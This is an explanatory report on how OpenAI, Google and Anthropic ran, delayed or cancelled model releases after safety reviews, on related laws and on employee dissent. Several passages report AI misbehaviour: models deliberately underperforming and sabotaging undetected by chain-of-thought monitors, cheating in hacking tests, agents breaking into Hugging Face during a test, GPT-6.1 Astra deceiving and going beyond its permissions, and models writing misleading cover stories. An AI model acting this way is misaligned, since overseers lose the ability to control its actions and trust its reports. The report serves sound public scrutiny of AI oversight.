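Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. At this level, OpenAI needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

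OpenAI said it would test Astra further, slow its development until the right safeguards were ready, and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold and its new safeguards were good enough for release. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, each model was given very hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, and Astra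 never did. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorised, and let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. If it had only wanted to look careful, it could have chosen safeguards that inconvenienced customers less.

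OpenAI first released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

The order of events suggests that the review delayed the release. OpenAI's testers got a result that triggered an existing written rule, and the company announced a slowdown the next day. But OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the four weeks between the finding and the launch was delay.

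A security breach caused part of the slowdown. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role. A few days before the Astra announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

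OpenAI may also have had commercial motives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a "critical" rating advertises a model's abilities. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, called the company's effort legitimate but also argued that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused.

None of these motives explains why OpenAI slowed this model the day after this finding. The review probably caused some of the delay, and the July breach probably made the company more willing to accept it.

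### The worry that remained at launch

Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, Sol. Such models write out their reasoning as they work, in a "chain of thought" that OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misbehaviour. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected too.

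OpenAI had some reassuring evidence. Testers had told the model to evade oversight, which is different from a model deciding to do so. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and said the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

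But some of this reassurance depends on the monitors. A model that gets fewer flags may be behaving better or leaving less evidence. The test in which Astra never tried to cheat is stronger support because it measured what the model did. Still, any test result is somewhat less convincing when a model can underperform undetected.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its ability to monitor such models. Three days after the launch, he wrote in an essay, "Our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing," according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. He also wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. OpenAI called the decline serious but treated it as a problem for further research,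 and released the model. The hacking result had triggered a rule in the framework, but the company had more freedom to decide how to respond to the monitoring result.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

The safety review of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a review with the power to stop a release. OpenAI planned to release the model in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September and that OpenAI later confirmed it.

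Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within the task and permissions it had been given or report accurately enough on its own work. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive than the previous version. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back.

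These are behavioural faults, like the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update. After that update, OpenAI promised to let such faults block a launch, and the cancellation is good evidence that it kept this promise at least once.

Commercial reasons explain this decision less well. OpenAI's developer conference was approaching, and a new model would have been useful to show there. Jain said the model had improved in other ways, so the company doesn't seem to have used safety as an excuse for a weak product.

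OpenAI still had less to lose by cancelling the release than it might have had. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, so customers already had a new, very capable model. For GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI had similarly been ready to release an earlier, already tested version if the final tests gave an alarming result. Releasing another badly behaved agent after the July breach could also have done the company a lot of damage. The review process would face a harder test if a model failed when OpenAI had no other new model to sell and a competitor was ahead. Jain also did not say what score the model had needed, so outsiders can't check whether the next model is held to the same standard.

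### Gemini 4 Argon's staged release

On 30 September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to a small group of cybersecurity defenders. It said it would widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers. It also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release (Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The restriction is a sensible precaution because defenders can use such a model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it.

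But there is little evidence that a safety review caused the long wait for a new flagship model. In May, chief executive Sundar Pichai said Google's next major model would come in June. People widely expected this to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out. Axios reported in July that poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason. On the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found its performance lacking, which Google said was inaccurate. Google kept releasing its smaller Flash models during those months.

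The review may have influenced who got Argon first, but performance and staffing problems seem more likely to have caused the missed June date. Mills noted that the extra time might look better amid the debate over AI safety. We should be careful about crediting the review for the delay, because a company whose model is late for ordinary reasons can now give safety as a more flattering explanation.

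Google published its safety documents on 13 October, 13 days after the first outside users got access. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave the detailed results. The report runs to more than 90 pages, compared with seven for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, with sections on independent testing for each of the first three. It also covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them. According to the report, Argon automates some parts of AI research but does not significantly speed it up from end to end.

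The 13-day wait was shorter than the 22-day wait for that first card, and far fewer people had the model in the meantime. Google could also cite its framework's exception for trusted testers, but security defenders who use a model for their own work are a slightly different group and might have wanted the report as much as anyone.

### Anthropic's restricted models and paused training

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. The model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities in internal tests. Anthropic gave it to about 50 vetted security partners. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards that block high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* gives these dates.

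In this case, a finding from testing seems to have changed both who could use the model and what the public version would do. Commercial reasons explain why Anthropic ended the restriction better than why it imposed it. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering on 1 June, eight days before Fable 5 came out, and a leading public model would help to attract investors. Restricting the model in April meant giving up sales to everyone outside the partner group, though it may have given Anthropic a reputation for having the strongest model.

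Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing national security. Anthropic had to disable both for all its customers. The government was concerned about a reported jailbreak, which Anthropic said had produced only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic was releasing new models again by July. The order shows that a government can stop a model more abruptly than any internal committee has, but it came after Anthropic's own review had allowed the release.

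Anthropic also cites delays in training. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, in April the company spent about a month without changing its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, because it had frozen changes to them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including some in which a model could cheat.

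After its models took unauthorised actions during security tests in July, Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and suspended some of its hacking tests on unreleased models. The company said it needed time to add live monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they had to meet set security criteria before going back. By September most of the training had resumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that its internal hacking tests were running again, with better isolation.

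These pauses seem to have been genuine and costly, but incidents caused them, and they held up training and testing. Anthropic did not identify a model whose release it delayed as a result. The pauses also fit awkwardly with the company's claim in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By then it had already paused some training, which may still have been on hold. The claim and the pauses are compatible, because pausing some training tasks is a much smaller step than pausing a whole model, but customers and competitors would have learned more if they had heard about both at once.

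Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an older example. He said in February 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and held it back, at great commercial cost, for fear of starting an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Even if his account is accurate, the company held the model back because of a strategic judgement about the industry, not because of a safety test.

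Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Nolan that the temporary slowdowns at both companies were a good first step (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). He wanted predictable pacing that others could verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism applies better to the training pauses than to Astra's delay, since OpenAI had published the threshold behind that delay in advance.

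### When a company changes the rule

A company that cannot meet its own rule can stop the release, break the rule, or change it. Changing the rule openly is better than ignoring it, because outsiders can compare the old text with the new. But the new rule may be weaker, and a company will most want to weaken a rule when following it is about to hurt its business.

Anthropic keeps a public change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than the policy's three-month interval allowed. Its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to find out what a model can do. The breach was small, Anthropic reported it honestly, and the looser rule may well have produced better tests.

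The May 2025 change is harder to defend as an improvement. Anthropic amended a footnote so that its "ASL-3" security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic began using its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it relaxed the standard shortly before or after having to meet it.

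Anthropic made the largest revision, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the protections were not ready. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops this language and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

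Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't control the total risk. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that the thresholds were hard to measure. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that it is high either. Longer studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive.

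Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They were at first rather negative about the revision, but concluded that being honest about constraints was better than retaining a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also point out that the old pledge was weaker than many readers believed, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections.

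*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In a narrow sense it had not, because it published the new policy by the date the policy took effect and said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But people had relied on the pledge to pause because it seemed to bind the company in the future. Such a pledge gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it before it has to act on it.

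The revision lowered the standard in at least one place where Anthropic was close to having to meet it. On 10 February, the company said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Crossing it would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the most pressing risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, so Anthropic avoided the requirement. It still did some of the work, because it had promised to write sabotage risk reports for its new frontier models and published one for Opus 4.6.

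In other respects the policy became stricter. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it went ahead with its models, including some that it uses only internally. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. An amendment in April allowed the trust to request such a review.

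Anthropic also still commits to delaying a very capable model if the company has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the model is safe, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it has not matched them. The Next Web's statement that the policy promises only to match competitors is too harsh, because Anthropic also promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever others do. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless, though Anthropic clarified in April that it may.

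OpenAI's delay of Astra six months later is some evidence against the view that no company can realistically slow down alone. The evidence is limited because a delay of a few weeks sets a company back much less than the open-ended pause Anthropic had in mind. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by then, after loosening parts of it in 2025, so the rule that delayed Astra may not remain in the same form.

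### What the law requires

Until 2025, a developer that skipped or rushed a safety review could usually be held only to its own policy and voluntary promises. Three laws have started to change this, and Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own informed them.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Completed review | Report | Following its own policy | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Only as the company's policy provides | Public, by the time of deployment | Required | $1 million per violation |
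| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Only as the company's policy provides | Public, by the time of deployment | Required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Required | To the regulator, with public summaries where necessary | Required of companies that signed the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

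SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The company must explain in the framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and takes the results into account when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law does not prescribe any test, a minimum testing time or a maximum acceptable level of risk.

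The law's rule on publication is firmer. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. This fills a gap in the White House and Seoul promises, which set no deadline. A three-week wait like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card would now be hard to defend, whatever label the company gave the model. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment, so testers can have the model before the report appears. A staged release to customers for their own work would probably count.

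A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Only California's attorney general can sue. The law covers a narrow range of harm. It defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it would not have required tests for the harms in the GPT-4o lawsuits.

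New York came closer to letting the law stop a release. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and follow California's approach. The amended law requires developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

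The EU AI Act is the only one of the three that directly requires a review. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to do so, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. That is enough to affect when a company launches a model, whereas a $1 million penalty in California might cost it less than delaying the launch by a day.

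The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. A company still makes the first judgement about its own model, but it must explain its reasons to a regulator. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, has sections on giving evaluators adequate resources and promoting "a healthy risk culture". Rules like these could eventually help with compressed reviews, which a requirement to publish on time does not address.

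A company's best-known safety policy may not be the one it is legally required to follow. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties. So a company could depart from its better-known policy without necessarily breaking the law, unless it also misled people about what it was doing.

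### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself for models at that risk level, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires the company to follow its own framework.

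OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that had both high hacking ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no definitive test for such independence but judged from other evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

The dispute is over what OpenAI had to do once it had the result of its safety review. Nobody involved denies that the company reviewed the model or that it published a report on time. OpenAI's reading of its framework may be what its staff intended, but the company benefited from ambiguity in a document it had written, and it relied on indirect evidence about the ability that mattered. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so its complaint has legal force only if the attorney general takes it up. OpenAI could have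 avoided most of the argument by clarifying the framework before the release and publishing its reasons, as the law allows.

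## How did employees respond?

Groups such as The Midas Project can check a developer only against the documents it publishes, but employees know how long the tests took and who read the results. The public learned of the test in India, the week of GPT-4o testing and the hurried testing of o3 largely from current and former employees. But few of the people who resigned gave a hurried or skipped review as their main reason. Most cited something broader, such as distrust of the leadership or a lack of support for safety research. In OpenAI's largest staff protest, in November 2023, nearly all employees sided with the chief executive.

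### Objecting to managers and executives

In 2023, before he resigned, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose account revealed the Indian test, told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources guarding against AI's risks, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald. By his account, Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. Other former employees have described similar responses. In October 2026, *New York* magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews, mentions leaders who listened carefully and promised changes they did not make.

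Miles Brundage's job was to raise such concerns, as an adviser to OpenAI's executives and directors on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. In October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had already told them "a fair amount" about the gaps he saw. Such advice stays inside the company, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the leadership took.

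Internal objections have sometimes had an effect. The Preparedness team's warning about the GPT-4o schedule led to a fallback plan, though not to more days of testing. By 2026 some researchers had far more leverage, because companies were competing for them with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped push the company towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI replied that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology.

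These victories were on political issues, and Curi does not report that researchers delayed a launch. The people with the most leverage are also the ones who make models more capable. Someone who runs biology tests may be much easier to replace.

Employees who object may also risk losing their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. According to Tech Brew (2026), the company cited sexual discrimination, which she denies. On 1 October, OpenAI fired three more employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" that keeping systems safe requires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) identifies the three as safety researchers. OpenAI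 may have had good grounds in each case, but colleagues deciding whether to object would have noticed who was fired.

### Telling the directors, and the letter for Altman

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati took their complaints about Altman to OpenAI's directors, who dismissed him on 17 November. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Altman returned within days, and all the directors who had opposed him except Adam D'Angelo stepped down.

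Loyalty is the simplest explanation for the employees' support of Altman. He had led the company through the success of ChatGPT, and many employees liked him and thought the directors had treated him badly.

Money probably mattered too. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the dismissal coincided with a tender offer, which would let employees sell some of their shares to investors. The planned sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if the company collapsed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because nearly everyone signed, including recent recruits who would have had few shares to sell. Microsoft had also offered jobs to anyone who left, which made the threat to leave less risky.

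The directors told their staff very little. Their statement gave no examples of Altman's lack of candour, so employees could not have learned from it about the Indian test or the unapproved enhancements to GPT-4. Hetzner reported that Toner gave her first long account of the reasons six months later. Most of the staff didn't know a review had been bypassed, so they can't have been weighing that against Altman's other qualities.

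Signing didn't prove that someone was satisfied either. Murati and Sutskever both signed, Sutskever despite his memo and his vote to dismiss Altman. He said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. When colleagues can see who has signed, the last few holdouts also face some pressure to join.

The letter is good evidence that OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back and the company intact, but almost no evidence of what they thought of its safety reviews. Later employees could see from it that complaining to the directors might not work, since the directors who acted on such complaints had lost their seats.

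### Speaking anonymously to reporters

The most specific complaints about hurried testing came from anonymous sources, including the three who described the week of GPT-4o testing and the eight who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025. Anonymity protects sources, but it also means readers can't judge whether they ran the tests or heard about them secondhand.

By November 2026, the anonymous complaints had shifted to unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

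Two technical problems worried them. More capable models get better at earning their training rewards by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. They also show less of their reasoning, and sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid it entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Their account goes further than OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra.

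Employees with direct knowledge of the issue told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said that delays to the early training of a recent model had allowed time for more security work.

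The sources in this account feared a decision that executives had yet to make, and none of them described a review that a company had skipped or compressed. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier is some reason to think the executives might decide well. But the complaint is in one way more serious than those of 2024 and 2025, because if a model can mislead the people testing it, giving them another month may not help much.

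Anthropic's reply also points to a weakness in keeping dangerous models inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, before any release decision, so a review held only before a public launch would have come too late.

The phrase "many employees" is hard to interpret. Two dozen sources are a lot for one article, but some may not work at either company, and they came to the reporter because they knew about the debate. The account is strong evidence of a serious internal argument, but we can't infer much from it about how many people were on each side.

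### Resigning

Resignations give us names and reasons, though the reasons are often less specific than headlines suggest.

| Person and employer | Left | Main reason given | Did they cite a hurried or skipped review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI | February 2024 | Lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself | Partly: he said it put deployment ahead of rigour |
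| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | As an example: the Indian test |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Disagreed with the leadership about priorities | Not specifically |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | No |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI | Late 2024 | Brundage's departure and the end of their team | Not when she left, but in court in 2026 |
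| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | The race to build superintelligence | No |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | October 2026 | Too little care as launches followed one another | Yes, as a general pattern |

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI is the best-known case, and people often link it to GPT-4o because he left the week the model launched. He had co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about core priorities for some time, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

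"Processes" could include release reviews, but most of his complaint was about resources. He wanted OpenAI to devote much more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models. About six people familiar with his team told Fortune that the company had never given the team the 20% of computing power it had promised (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI's leaders answered that they did not yet know when future models would reach their safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*).

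Kokotajlo came closer to naming a skipped review. In his farewell email he wrote that OpenAI was "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". He later cited the Indian test as an example of how rarely the company's safety procedures seemed to slow anything down. By his account, the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from extending the product to more users. But Kokotajlo said he had been told that the test went ahead without the DSB's approval, so at least part of his account was second-hand.

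Brundage doesn't fit well among the people usually listed as having quit in protest. When he left, he called his job a dream job, said he was excited to see OpenAI invest more in safety culture, and advised most people to take a job there if they could. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, but he thought the leadership would agree. Five months later, he was much harsher about an OpenAI post on safety, saying it implied that a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting, and should "otherwise, just keep shipping". He may well have held this view all along, but he didn't give it as his reason for leaving.

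Campbell had worked with Brundage on AGI readiness. She told colleagues that, with him gone and their team closed, she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside the company. Steven Adler, who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". Neither cited a particular safety review as the reason for leaving.

Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial (Fortune, 2024).

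### The departures of 2026

The departures of 2026 involved more companies. In one week in February, Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a warning that "the world is in peril", and Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Two co-founders left xAI within 24 hours of each other, although neither publicly cited a safety complaint. It is hard to see a pattern in these four departures, although *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (Intelligibberish, 2026) treats them as one. Sharma was vague about his grievances, and his letter referred to several global crises besides AI.

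Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew more attention. He had worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

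Two senior Anthropic researchers then publicly backed some of his claims while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This was a change from 2024, when most critics at OpenAI spoke anonymously or after leaving. But Hubinger and Marks were agreeing that the technology is dangerous, and neither accused Anthropic of cutting a review short.

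Robinson was perhaps the best placed of all the people who resigned to judge the pace of reviews. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. He praised his colleagues' efforts but said the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one mistake from causing a disaster.

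OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These steps address the agents' escape from testing, which Robinson had cited, but not his complaint about the pace of launches. OpenAI could have answered that complaint better by pointing to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had cancelled that same week. One cancelled launch in more than three years is compatible with Robinson's account, though it shows that OpenAI could stop a launch.

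The eight people in *New York* magazine gave equally varied reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better outside a company. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how many reviews were rushed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the share of the company they had already earned), which could be worth a large sum. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in an article that Willison quoted on his blog.

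In two cases that Vox examined in a second report, the documents expired after seven days. In that time, the departing employee had to read a long legal agreement, find a lawyer and decide whether to risk what might be millions of dollars.

Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose his equity, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. Jacob Hilton, another researcher, had signed about a year earlier, and wrote in May 2024 that he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Most people would probably have done the same, so the silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is not evidence that they had no complaints.

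Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the provision. Business Insider, citing Vox, reported that he had signed incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 for the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and that these gave the company broad powers. His signature doesn't prove he knew about the provision, since chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely. The provision could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it.

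OpenAI said it would remove the clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it. On 1 July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, accusing OpenAI of illegally barring staff from disclosing safety risks. Senator Grassley then cited their complaint in a letter to OpenAI about its agreements.

### The "right to warn" letter and testimony

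On 4 June 2024, current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The named signatories included Kokotajlo, Saunders, Hilton and two other former OpenAI employees, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Kokotajlo said several people still at OpenAI signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind also signed.

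Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, reproduces the letter's four requests. The signatories asked companies to:

- stop banning criticism about risks, or punishing it by withholding vested equity;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the directors, regulators and an independent organisation;
- let employees raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
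- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help because those laws concern illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. In the Indian test, for example, Microsoft had bypassed a review board that the two companies had set up themselves, so an employee who reported it might not have been reporting a violation of any law.

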